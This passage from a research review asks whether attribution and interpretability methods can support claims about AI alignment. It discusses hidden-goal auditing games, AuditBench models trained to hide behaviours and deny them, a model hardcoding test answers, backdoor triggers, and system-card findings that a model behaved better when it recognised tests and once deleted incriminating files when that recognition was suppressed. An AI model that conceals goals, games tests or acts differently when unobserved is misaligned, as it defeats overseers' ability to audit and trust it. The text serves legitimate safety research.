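| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Patching each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blended embeddings | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
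| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

EAP-IG with blended embeddings did best overall. Surprisingly, patching each connection did badly on Qwen and on the known circuit, even though the gradient methods only approximate it. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for patching because it is so slow. They add that patching measures each connection separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many together, although the gradient methods share that weakness.

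The near-zero distances are less impressive than they look because the score averages evenly over circuit size, so circuits with more than 50% of the connections account for half of it. A method whose circuits failed completely below 1% of the connections and matched the model perfectly above that would still score 0.01. The benchmark also uses the same kind of replacement to find circuits and to test them, which favours methods that rely on it.

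Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report other teams' results on the benchmark. One team averaged the scores from several methods, which raised the performance ratio for indirect objects in GPT-2 small to 2.43, from 1.85 for EAP-IG with blended embeddings. Circuits with a ratio that far above 1 describe the model poorly. Another team dropped connections whose effect had an unstable sign, helping on some examples and hurting on others. Its distances were 0.08 or less on eight of the nine model-task combinations it entered, but 0.45 on the ninth, where plain EAP had 0.09. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner and that the best method depends on the measure.

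### Finding the features behind bad replies

Attribution can also score the internal features that a sparse autoencoder extracts. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) used it at OpenAI to look for features that cause unwanted replies. An earlier OpenAI study had compared a model before and after harmful fine-tuning and selected the features whose activations changed most. That approach requires two closely related models, and the features that change most may not cause the behaviour. Testing every feature directly would have taken too much compute, because their autoencoders typically have about two million features.

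The new method needs only the misbehaving model. The researchers sample an unwanted and an acceptable reply to the same prompt. For each reply, they estimate how much harder the model would find it to produce if a feature had its average strength:

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the list of activations at one token of the prompt, ā is its average over many prompts, d is the feature's direction, and g is the gradient of the loss, which is lower when the reply is more probable. If g · d is −0.2 and the feature is 3 above its average, δ is 0.6, so removing the excess should raise the loss by about 0.6. The researchers average δ over the prompt and subtract the score for the acceptable reply. If the two scores are 0.6 and 0.5, the difference is only 0.1, and the feature mostly supports what the two replies have in common. They then average the differences over many pairs of replies.

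A plain gradient would favour features that could produce the reply if someone increased their activation. Multiplying the gradient by the activation restricts the search to features that were active on the prompt. The estimate is still linear, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing warn that it is poor where the loss is flat. They suggest integrated gradients there but did not use the method.

They tried the method on two models. The first had learned to give inaccurate health information and then begun to misbehave in unrelated ways, a pattern known as emergent misalignment. Using 35 pairs of replies, they selected the 100 features with the largest differences. Many of these had directions close to those of output words such as "outrage", "murdering" and "fraudulent". For the second model, which sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have, they used 148 pairs.

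The researchers tested each candidate feature by steering. They subtracted its direction from the misbehaving model's activations to see whether behaviour improved, and added it to the activations of a separate, well-behaved model to see whether behaviour got worse. GPT-5 graded the new replies. In both tests, the 100 features chosen by attribution included more that changed the behaviour than the 100 chosen by activation difference, and their average effect was larger.

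The same feature ranked first in both searches. It is most active on heated political argument. Steering with it produced provocative, aggressive text, and increased misalignment by 53% and unwanted endorsement by 40%, more than any other candidate. This shows that amplifying the feature can produce these behaviours. The evidence that it contributed to the original replies comes from the attribution scores and from the improvement when the researchers subtracted features from the misbehaving models.

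### One problem or several?

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that scoring inputs, training examples and internal components is one problem. Each kind of method divides responsibility for an output among a set of items, and researchers in three separate communities have arrived at the same techniques:

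| Technique | Parts of the input | Training examples | Internal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one item | Grey out part of an image | Retrain without one example | Activation patching |
| Average over subsets | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Use gradients | Gradient × input | Compare training and test gradients | Attribution patching |
| Fit a linear model | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

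Datamodels predict a model's output from the list of examples used to train it, and COAR predicts the output from the list of components left in place. Zhang and colleagues expect faster progress if researchers share methods across attribution to inputs, training data, and components. For instance, researchers use second-order gradients, which capture interactions between pairs of items, for inputs and training data but not yet for components.

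EAP-IG is good evidence for their view. Hanna and colleagues recognised a flaw that researchers had already found in input attribution, and the existing remedy worked. Because the methods use the same mathematics, they also have some of the same weaknesses, such as dependence on a baseline and scores that ignore interactions.

On the opposing view, a list of important components is not yet a mechanism, because it leaves out what the components compute and how they work together. Nanda makes this point about patching, which tracks where information goes, "not what computation is done". In GPT-2 small, patching the residual stream shows that information about the repeated name moves from the second "John" to the last word around layers 7 and 8. The model may detect the repetition at the second "John" and send a signal onwards, or it may send the name itself and detect the repetition at the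 last word. Both accounts fit the patching results. To distinguish between them, Wang and colleagues needed further experiments on what the heads transmit.

The other half of the benchmark tests more directly whether researchers can find a particular variable inside a model. In Llama-3.1 8B, Mueller and colleagues looked for the "carry" in two-digit addition. The sum 17 + 25 carries a one, while 30 + 47 does not. If researchers have found the activations that hold the carry, copying them from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The best method produced the expected answer in 65% of cases at its best layer, compared with 45% when the whole list of activations was replaced. Mueller and colleagues see only faint signs of success, and suggest that the model may not use a carry at all or may store it in a form that their methods cannot find. A more flexible method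 in the later competition also reached only 65%. Yet the circuits for arithmetic in the same model had a distance of 0.00 to 0.01, so researchers could locate the connections that matter for the task without establishing what those connections compute.

OpenAI's study has a similar limit. It identifies a feature that can be used to change the model's behaviour, but does not explain why training on bad health advice makes that feature matter, or how later layers turn it into a harmful reply.

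The two views conflict less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues call component attribution one branch of mechanistic interpretability, and they acknowledge that adding up scores for separate components leaves out the relations between them. Attribution can also trace connections between parts of a model. In *Decompose the Model*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2024) grouped the activations of ResNet50, an image network, into concepts such as "bird chest" and "round head". They then used integrated gradients to score how much each concept in one layer contributes to each concept in a later one. These scores form a graph across the network's layers, in which two bird species share some concepts.

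Even such a graph doesn't show how each step is computed. Two earlier concepts can receive the same scores whether a later concept requires both of them or either one is enough, as the inputs of AND and OR do.

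## Can LIME, SHAP and similar methods support claims about alignment?

An AI system is aligned if it pursues the aims that its developers and users intend. Claims about alignment vary in strength, and input attribution supports some much better than others. Suppose a bank's chatbot recommends investment funds and justifies each choice by the fund's low cost. An auditor might make any of four claims about it:

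| Claim | Example | Evidence that would establish it | What input attribution can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | This reply recommended Fund A because the customer had praised it | Repeated runs with and without the praise | A shortlist of parts of the prompt to test |
| General reliance | The chatbot tends to recommend whatever the customer has praised | The same change in many representative prompts | Patterns across many explained replies |
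| Hidden goal | The chatbot steers customers towards the bank's own funds, whatever reasons it gives | Choices in varied situations that the goal predicts and the stated reasons do not, or evidence from inside the model | Signs that a reply depended on something its stated reasons leave out |
| Absence | The chatbot has no such goal | A proof, or tests that cover every situation in which the goal could matter | Very little |

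### The husky and the wolf

LIME's best-known success was in showing what a classifier relies on in general. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

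The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. The classifier got eight right and misclassified a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned the snow or background rose from 12 to 25.

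The conditions favoured LIME because snow is easy to see, image patches can represent it, and the two errors were already a clue. No control group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so the second look may account for part of the improvement. The study also didn't test a good classifier, so it does not show whether the explanations would have made students suspicious of that too.

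Ribeiro and colleagues also trained a second version of their newsgroup classifier after removing many of the misleading words from its training data. The original did better on newsgroup posts it had not seen (94.0% correct, against 88.6%) but worse on a new collection of web pages about atheism and Christianity (57.3%, against 69.0%). People recruited online, who were not experts in machine learning, were good at picking the version that did better on the web pages when shown explanations of both.

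In another experiment, non-experts read explanations of the original classifier and marked words it should ignore. The researchers removed the words, retrained the classifier and repeated the process twice with new participants. After about 11 minutes of human work in total, the classifiers were much more accurate on the web pages, which the participants had never seen. The participants had used the explanations to identify likely faults, and the improved accuracy confirmed them.

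### Cues the user does not suspect

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations also help people who do not know what to look for. They trained image classifiers to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. For example, in hand X-rays used to estimate bone age, they added the tag "MGH" only to images of children before puberty. The other tasks were grading knee X-rays and recognising dog breeds.

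The researchers first measured reliance on the cue directly. They took images that lacked the cue and that the classifier had not assigned to a given class, such as "before puberty", added the cue, and calculated the share that switched to that class. They counted a classifier as relying on the cue if the share was above 85%, and as normal if it was below 10% for every cue and class. This test is good evidence of general reliance and does not use attribution, but the analyst has to know which cue to add.

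The researchers then computed attribution maps with four gradient-based methods. They did not test LIME or SHAP. The table shows the structural similarity between the maps for tagged images and an ideal map that highlights only the tag. Identical images have a similarity of 1.

| Method | X-rays, model relies on tag | X-rays, model ignores tag | Dogs, model relies on tag | Dogs, model ignores tag |
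|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag whether the model relied on it or ignored it. On the dog photographs, the two cases were almost indistinguishable, and the plain gradient scored higher for the model that ignored the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to test the model, but by itself it is weak evidence that the model relies on the tag. The methods did worse on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

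An analyst who does not suspect the tag may look only at images without it, where no map can highlight it. On these images, the maps for the two kinds of model had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 for every method except Guided Backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues call this weak similarity, so the maps did differ. But an analyst could not tell from the difference that a tag caused it, and an analyst with one suspect model has no normal model to compare it with. Networks that differ only in their random seed can also produce quite different maps, as they did in the electrocardiogram study.

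*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to evaluate explanations when the cue is unknown, and concludes that some explanations may be effective. This result is more favourable, but the method too compares models that rely on a spurious cue with models that don't, so it still needs a clean model.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group about possible spurious cues but not the other. For a classifier that relied on such a cue, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not participants had been warned. The maps made people less confident in this classifier but did not lead them to reject it. SmoothGrad users gave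 the normal classifier a median of 4, so the maps did not make them distrust classifiers in general.

Only the group that had been warned and used TCAV gave the bad classifier a median rating below 3, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines in advance. Someone must therefore suspect the cue first, so the result does not help with unknown cues.

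### Faults planted in image models

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested feature attribution methods on backdoors, which resemble the hidden behaviours that worry alignment researchers. They altered a small share of the training images so that the network learned to give a wrong answer when a trigger appeared. For example, a smiley emoji anywhere in a photograph made the network answer "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time.

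The test made the task easier for attribution methods because every image already contained a trigger. The researchers applied 16 methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, to 100 images and two networks. They calculated the correlation between each attribution map and the true position of the trigger patch. As a baseline, they used an edge detector, which does not use the network.

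Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. It covers one region of the image at a time and records the change in output, which suits a fault confined to a single patch. LIME, Shapley value sampling and three other methods beat the edge detector modestly on average, but KernelSHAP and integrated gradients did not.

The correlation is a strict measure. If the network recognises the emoji by its eyes, a map that highlights only the eyes is right but scores poorly, because the measure compares it with the whole patch. A person might also be able to find the trigger from a noisy map. Still, if a method barely outperforms a program that doesn't use the network at all, its maps are poor evidence of what the network does.

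Casper and colleagues also tested methods that don't need images containing the trigger. These methods construct new images, or search for natural ones, that produce the suspicious output. The researchers showed the results to 100 people per method and asked them to pick the true trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. The best methods did clearly better than that, but none reached 50% on average, and none worked in general for triggers that change the style of the whole image. Even so, these methods can look for inputs that nobody has collected, which attribution cannot do.

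### Changing part of a prompt

An analyst can test whether a language model's reply depends on one part of the prompt by changing that part and running the model again. Suppose a customer gives the bank's chatbot the costs of several funds, asks for a recommendation and adds, "I've heard good things about Fund A." Replies vary from run to run, so the analyst runs each version of the prompt 100 times. The counts in this table are invented.

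| Remark in the prompt | Replies recommending Fund A | Replies recommending Fund B |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for Fund A | 62 | 21 |
| No remark | 20 | 55 |
| Irrelevant remark of the same length | 22 | 53 |
| Praise for Fund B | 9 | 80 |

The praise for Fund A raises the share of replies that recommend it by 62% − 20% = 42 percentage points. The standard error is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 100 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 100) ≈ 0.063

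so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 30 to 54 points. The irrelevant remark has almost no effect, so the length of the prompt is not the explanation. Praise for Fund B moves the recommendations the other way, which suggests that the chatbot follows the customer's opinion and does not simply favour Fund A.

Without the praise, about 20 of the 100 replies would still have recommended Fund A. At least 42 of the 62 recommendations, or about two in three, therefore depended on the praise, but the analyst cannot tell from the test which ones.

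SHAP scores for the same prompt would measure something slightly different, because they also include versions of the prompt without the costs. The praise could get a high score because it matters when the chatbot has no other information. The direct test keeps the costs in the prompt but, like leave-one-out attribution, can miss redundant information.

The same test works for hints, such as a note in an exam question that gives away the answer. It can also show that a chatbot's explanation is incomplete. If the chatbot's replies justify Fund A by its cost and never mention the customer's praise, they leave out something that changed the recommendation. This is some evidence that the chatbot's stated reasoning differs from its actual computation, but it does not identify a goal. Training may have rewarded agreement with customers, or the chatbot may treat the praise as information about the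 fund's quality. To test whether the chatbot aims to sell the bank's own products, the analyst would have to move the bank's name from one fund to another while keeping the costs the same.

A result for one prompt also does not show that a model relies on a feature in general. In Malmqvist's study of adjectives, the effect an adjective had in a direct instruction could reverse when the model was asked to adopt a persona, such as an "extremely academic expert". He reports reversals in 9 of 25 combinations of model and adjective, although his table marks 10. The three for OpenAI's o3 involve effects no larger than 0.002. Other effects kept their direction, such as that of "sarcastic", which lowered Llama-3-70B's accuracy by between 0.07 and 0.26 in all three wordings he tried.

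The importance of the adjectives also depended on the questions. Malmqvist ranked all 100 adjectives by the size of their effect on two sets of exam questions, and the two rankings had a correlation of about zero for each of two models. Some of this disagreement must be noise, because he sampled so few subsets. He calls his analysis correlational, but he changed the prompts himself, so the scores can show that a word has an effect, though not why. Because the rankings differed between question sets, an auditor who wants to claim that a chatbot generally flatters its users has to test many topics and wordings.

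### Steps of written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. The model takes this text as input for everything it writes next, so an analyst can delete or change a step, let the model continue from there, and compare the answers across repeated runs. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* applies this idea.

A step can get a low score for two reasons. Suppose the chatbot's reasoning includes "Fund B charges 0.4%", the analyst changes this to 1.4%, and the chatbot still recommends Fund B. The recommendation may never have depended on the cost, in which case the written reasoning is misleading. Or the chatbot may have reread the correct figure in the customer's message. Changing the figure in both places would distinguish these explanations.

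A high score shows that the answer depends on the reasoning step, but the step may not state the original reason for the answer. If the customer's praise leads the chatbot to write "Fund A has the best management", and that sentence leads to the recommendation, the sentence will have a high score even though the praise appears nowhere in the reasoning. To detect this, the analyst also has to remove the praise from the prompt and check whether the chatbot still writes the sentence.

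### Records of what an agent did

An agent is a system that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, for example by searching a database, reading the result and then changing a booking. Its execution trace is the record of these actions and their results. Questions about an agent's alignment, such as why it abandoned one approach or ignored an instruction, often concern the whole sequence.

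*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) extends attribution to this setting. It ranks the parts of a trace, including user messages, tool results, stored memories and system instructions, by how much each contributed to a given behaviour. Researchers can compare these rankings with the benchmark's reference labels. The benchmark builds on work such as *Who&When* (2025) and *The Why Behind the Action* (2026), which studies how earlier parts of a trace influence an agent's later decisions. A high rank is again a hypothesis, which an analyst can test by removing or changing that part and rerunning the agent from that point.

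In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared attribution with direct analysis of traces. They collected 50 runs of an agent that handles airline bookings. GPT-5 judged each trace without being given the outcome, checking for six kinds of fault, such as choosing the wrong tool or losing track of the state of the booking. It marked lost state in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. The success rate was 37.5% in runs with that fault and 73.5% in the others.

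These figures are based on few cases. The percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, although the paper elsewhere reports 22 failures and 28 successes. The association does not prove that the fault caused the failures. Invalid tool calls were more common in successful runs, perhaps because agents that attempt more complicated actions make more small mistakes and recover from them.

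For the attribution side of the comparison, Chaduvula and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict success from the judge's six labels and computed SHAP scores for it. Failure to follow the user's intention ranked first and lost state second. They conclude that attribution can summarise which faults matter overall but cannot show where a particular run went wrong. This limit follows from the study's design, because the regression received six yes-or-no labels and none of the steps. Since SHAP explained the regression rather than the agent, the study does not test whether attribution over the agent's actual inputs could find the failure.

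Chaduvula and colleagues say that attribution at a single step could be informative if the analyst also records which other actions were available and what the agent knew at that point. For instance, an analyst might ask which parts of the trace made "cancel the booking" more probable than "ask the customer".

Other researchers turn the trace into an explanation. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) produces a step-by-step report and a short narrative for users, and identifies whether the agent's knowledge matches what it learns from its environment. People and language models rated the results on several qualities, including faithfulness, which here means agreement with the record of what the agent did, not with the model's internal steps. Such a record can prove that an agent deleted a file without permission, but that alone does not show whether the agent did so by mistake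 or in pursuit of a hidden goal.

### Behaviour that no sampled input triggers

All these methods explain outputs that someone has observed. If a model has a goal that affects its behaviour only in situations the auditor never samples, its outputs contain no trace of that goal. A simple invented formula shows why attribution cannot help. Let g(x) be an honest chatbot's score for recommending the bank's own fund in reply to prompt x, and let another chatbot compute

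f(x) = g(x) + 10 · ReLU(t(x) − 0.9)

where t(x) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the prompt resembles a trigger, such as a customer who has just inherited a fortune. As long as t(x) is below 0.9, the second term is zero and so is its gradient. If this holds for every prompt the auditor examines and every altered copy, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients give f exactly the same scores as g.

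The altered copies are unlikely to set off the trigger, because neither method can add a phrase that is missing from both the prompt and the background data. Running more queries on the same prompts does not solve this.

If one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger, an auditor who examines 1,000 random prompts has a 1% chance of including one. Finding nothing in 1,000 prompts allows the auditor to say, with 95% confidence, that the behaviour occurs in fewer than about 0.3% of similar prompts. For a chatbot with a million conversations a day, that could still mean up to about 3,000 cases daily. The auditor gets this bound from the outputs alone, and attribution scores do not improve it.

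Failures are also harder to find when they need a combination of circumstances, as half of the style and patch backdoors planted by Casper and colleagues do. For example, a green star makes the network mistake a wallet for an orangutan, but the network was trained to ignore the star on other objects. An auditor who tested the star on photographs of dogs could wrongly conclude that it has no effect. Casper and colleagues add that if an auditor already has examples of the failure, examining the network's outputs on them may be as useful as an interpretability tool. Auditors of language models trained to conceal a behaviour face the same problem.

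### Hypotheses and refutations

A defender of attribution can accept this limit and still point to two uses. The first is to suggest hypotheses, as the explanations of the newsgroup classifier did. An auditor with 10,000 chatbot conversations cannot test every phrase, but can compute approximate scores and test the phrases that score highest. The auditor should then measure the size of any effect on new conversations, because the highest scores in a large collection are partly due to chance.

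The second is to refute claims of independence. Suppose the bank states that its chatbot's recommendations never depend on the customer's name. A non-zero marginal SHAP score for the name is evidence against this, unless random variation between replies explains it. To confirm that the name matters, the auditor should run two realistic prompts that differ only in the name, many times each. If the recommendations differ reliably, the bank's claim is false. The impossibility theorem does not undermine this refutation, which rests on the direct test.

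Scores near zero on 1,000 prompts would not prove the bank right, because the name could still have a strong effect on other prompts. Even on the same prompts, the effects of a name can cancel out, as they do in XOR. Refuting the bank's claim also would not show why the chatbot uses the name. It might use the name to predict which language the customer prefers, or which customers are least likely to compare prices.

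## Does mechanistic interpretability support such claims better?

Mechanistic evidence adds least to claims about dependence, which an auditor can test more easily by changing the prompt, but it can help explain the result of that test. Suppose the bank's chatbot recommends Fund A instead of Fund B after the customer praises Fund A. If suppressing an internal feature for the customer's opinion switches the recommendation back to Fund B, the chatbot is more likely to be agreeing with the customer than treating the praise as information about the fund.

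Whichever method auditors use, they need to test a wide range of prompts before claiming that a model generally relies on a given factor, because the model can use different circuits for different wordings of the same task. The better argument for mechanistic methods is that they could reveal hidden goals. A chatbot that favours the bank's own funds and one that honestly compares costs may give the same replies to every prompt an auditor tries, but they must differ internally.

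### An auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) reports a test of whether auditors can find such a goal. The goal involved reward models, AI systems that imitate human judges by scoring a chatbot's replies during training. Anthropic's researchers made up 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented these errors as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited errors it had only read about. Since nothing else connects the behaviours, the researchers concluded that it had learned to aim for high scores from reward models. They also trained it never to admit to this goal.

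Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. After a period of open investigation, they received one example of its odd behaviour and had to explain the cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams that succeeded all had a sample of the training data, and their breakthrough was finding the documents about reward models. The fourth team had no training data and, according to *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, only black-box access. Its failure does not show whether the missing data or the missing internal access mattered more.

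The best-performing team used a sparse autoencoder, and one researcher found the documents in 90 minutes. The team gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features. One feature was most active on training text about the errors of reward models. Anthropic later found the documents equally well by using the same sentence as a query in a semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning. The team's success therefore may not show that the autoencoder had extracted something the model was hiding.

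The autoencoder did better when the investigation started from a behaviour. Searching for text similar to the chocolate omelette recipe finds only more recipes. The features active while the model wrote the recipe included some for reward-model errors, and switching these on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. This gives evidence about why the model wrote that reply, which neither the training data nor the reply itself provides. However, the researchers already knew the answer when they made this comparison, so it is less clear that an auditor would have picked out those features from the ones for cooking.

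The auditors also questioned the model in unusual ways. When they started its reply with text from an imaginary hidden scratchpad, it sometimes continued with a reminder not to mention reward models. Anthropic concludes that the work does not yet show whether interpretability is valuable for audits in practice.

### AuditBench

Four human teams are too few to compare tools, and they cannot repeat the game once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI investigator instead. It includes 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback.

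Each behaviour appears in four versions. The researchers instilled it with either 40,000 invented documents describing the behaviour or conversations demonstrating it. They then trained the model not to confess, either by having it imitate evasive replies or by a method that also penalises confessions. Models trained with the penalty were harder to audit.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one other tool. It ended each run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each of 13 configurations 16 times on every model. The table gives the overall results for chat alone, the black-box tools and one white-box tool.

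| Configuration | What the investigator could do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Give instructions and hold conversations | 35.5% |
| Three sampling tools | Write the start of the model's reply, have it write the user's message, or have it continue raw text | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same three tools with a helper | Have another model write up to 100 varied prompts for the tool | 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0% |
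| Petri | Read 50 conversations that another auditing agent had with the model | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Push the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The other four white-box tools were a second kind of steering, a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and activation oracles. The logit lens translates middle-layer activations into words as if they were the model's output, and activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about activations. None of the 13 configurations included a tool that scores parts of the input, so AuditBench does not compare mechanistic interpretability with feature attribution.

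White-box tools helped mainly on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and on evasive replies. On these models, the five tools raised the success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to an average of 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations and evasive replies, and they lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models whose training penalised confessions. The black-box tools with a helper also lost most of their advantage on the hardest models. On models trained on conversations and penalised for confessing, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

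Some tools worked better on individual models than the averages suggest. One easy model expressed scepticism about AI regulation when a user discussed specific laws. The investigator identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the autoencoder, which displayed features for AI governance and criticism of government. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with two of the black-box tools with a helper.

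Tools that produced correct evidence often failed to improve the result. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. In a model that cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers, the autoencoder found features for the format of competition problems, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Tools could also mislead the investigator. Models steered towards honesty often reported misalignment they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

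The design of the tools explains part of the white-box results. The autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracles always gave readings from the same 50 general prompts, whereas the helper model could write new prompts to follow up a suspicion. Readings from general prompts are unlikely to reveal a behaviour that depends on the user working at Anthropic, and no white-box tool helped to find that behaviour. However, the investigator could choose the prompts for the steering tools, and honesty steering was still harmful overall.

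AuditBench also includes no normal models and doesn't penalise wrong guesses. It measures how often an investigator suggests the right hypothesis, but not how often the investigator would wrongly flag a normal model. Sheshadri and colleagues add that behaviours instilled by narrow training may be easier to find than those that develop gradually, and that their main results come from a single base model.

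### System cards

A system card is a report in which a developer describes a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) uses evidence from the model's internals mainly to examine whether the model behaves well in tests partly because it recognises them. Anthropic gave the model 100 invented scenarios that offered a chance to misbehave, such as by deleting evidence before an inspection. The model misbehaved in none of them, but in over 80% it wrote that the situation looked like a test.

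The researchers compared the model's feature activations on these scenarios with those of an earlier version from the same training run. Features for fake or fictional content were among those whose activations had grown most. To find out whether recognising a test affected behaviour, the researchers suppressed 14 directions in the activations. Ten were autoencoder features, and four came from pairs of opposite sentences, such as one describing a scenario as fictional and one describing it as real.

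Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. For some directions, misconduct also rose from zero to at most 8–9%. As a control, Anthropic suppressed ten random features with equal force. The model then mentioned tests somewhat less often but never misbehaved, so a strong disturbance alone does not explain the misconduct. In one scenario, the model normally refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test. When the researchers suppressed a direction associated with being tested, the model deleted the files. This suggests that recognising a test can affect behaviour even when the model does not mention it.

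The evidence has some weaknesses. The feature that Anthropic labelled "fake or suspicious content" also makes words such as "fraud" more probable, so suppressing it may have made the model worse at recognising wrongdoing rather than at recognising a test. This objection applies less to the directions from paired sentences. Anthropic also chose the strength of the intervention by trial and error, looking for the largest effect that left the text coherent.

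The researchers also tested the features without intervening on the model. They took 1,000 replies from the earlier version, which misbehaved more often, and checked whether the features' natural activations predicted which replies were misaligned. Among replies that did not mention a test, the activations predicted misalignment better than chance, but only weakly. The evidence therefore supports the limited claim that recognising tests accounts for some of the model's good behaviour in them, but it does not establish a hidden goal. Anthropic says it does not understand the mechanism and that recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles. Even with recognition suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios.

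Anthropic's 2026 *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* also includes a broad alignment assessment. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary, Anthropic again used autoencoder features, with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", and used gradient attribution to identify the causally important ones. The approach resembles OpenAI's search for features behind bad replies. A label describes the text that generally activates a feature, so an active "strategic manipulation" feature might mean that the model is planning to manipulate someone or has detected manipulation in the prompt.

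### Concepts that the model does not write down

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words that the model is inclined to say, now or later. For each layer ℓ they calculate

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ ]

word probabilities = softmax( W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ) )

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, and h_final is the stream at the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The matrix J_ℓ is the average effect of a small change in h_ℓ on h_final, over 1,000 prompts. W_U is the matrix that normally converts the stream into logits. Averaging over many prompts separates the model's general tendency to express a concept from the way it uses the concept in one particular text.

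Words can rank highly in the lens without appearing in the prompt or the reply. In alignment tests, Gurnee and colleagues found "leverage" and "manipulation" during strategic deliberation, and sometimes "fake" and "fictional". Removing the representations behind "fake" and "fictional" could make the model misbehave when it otherwise had not, which agrees with the result in the Sonnet 4.5 system card. The lens also showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit errors in reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model inclined to write malicious code.

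These readings reveal more about unstated content than scores for the words of a prompt, because they can point to a concept that appears nowhere in the text. But a list of words does not show who intends to trick whom, and a researcher who already knows how the model was trained can more easily notice the telling words. Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. It covers only single-token concepts, and its readings are mostly meaningless in the first third of the layers.

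### Negative results for sparse autoencoders

Much of this evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which have done poorly in direct comparisons with simpler tools. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported such a comparison in 2025. They wanted to detect whether a user's prompt had a harmful purpose, including when the user had disguised it with a jailbreak (text designed to get past a model's safeguards). They compared probes based on autoencoder features with an ordinary linear probe, which computes a score directly from the list of activations a:

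score = w · a + b

The researchers fit the probes' w and b using 4,046 labelled prompts to Gemma 2 9B, then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources. The test prompts included new jailbreaks and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one for synonyms of words in a dangerous instruction.

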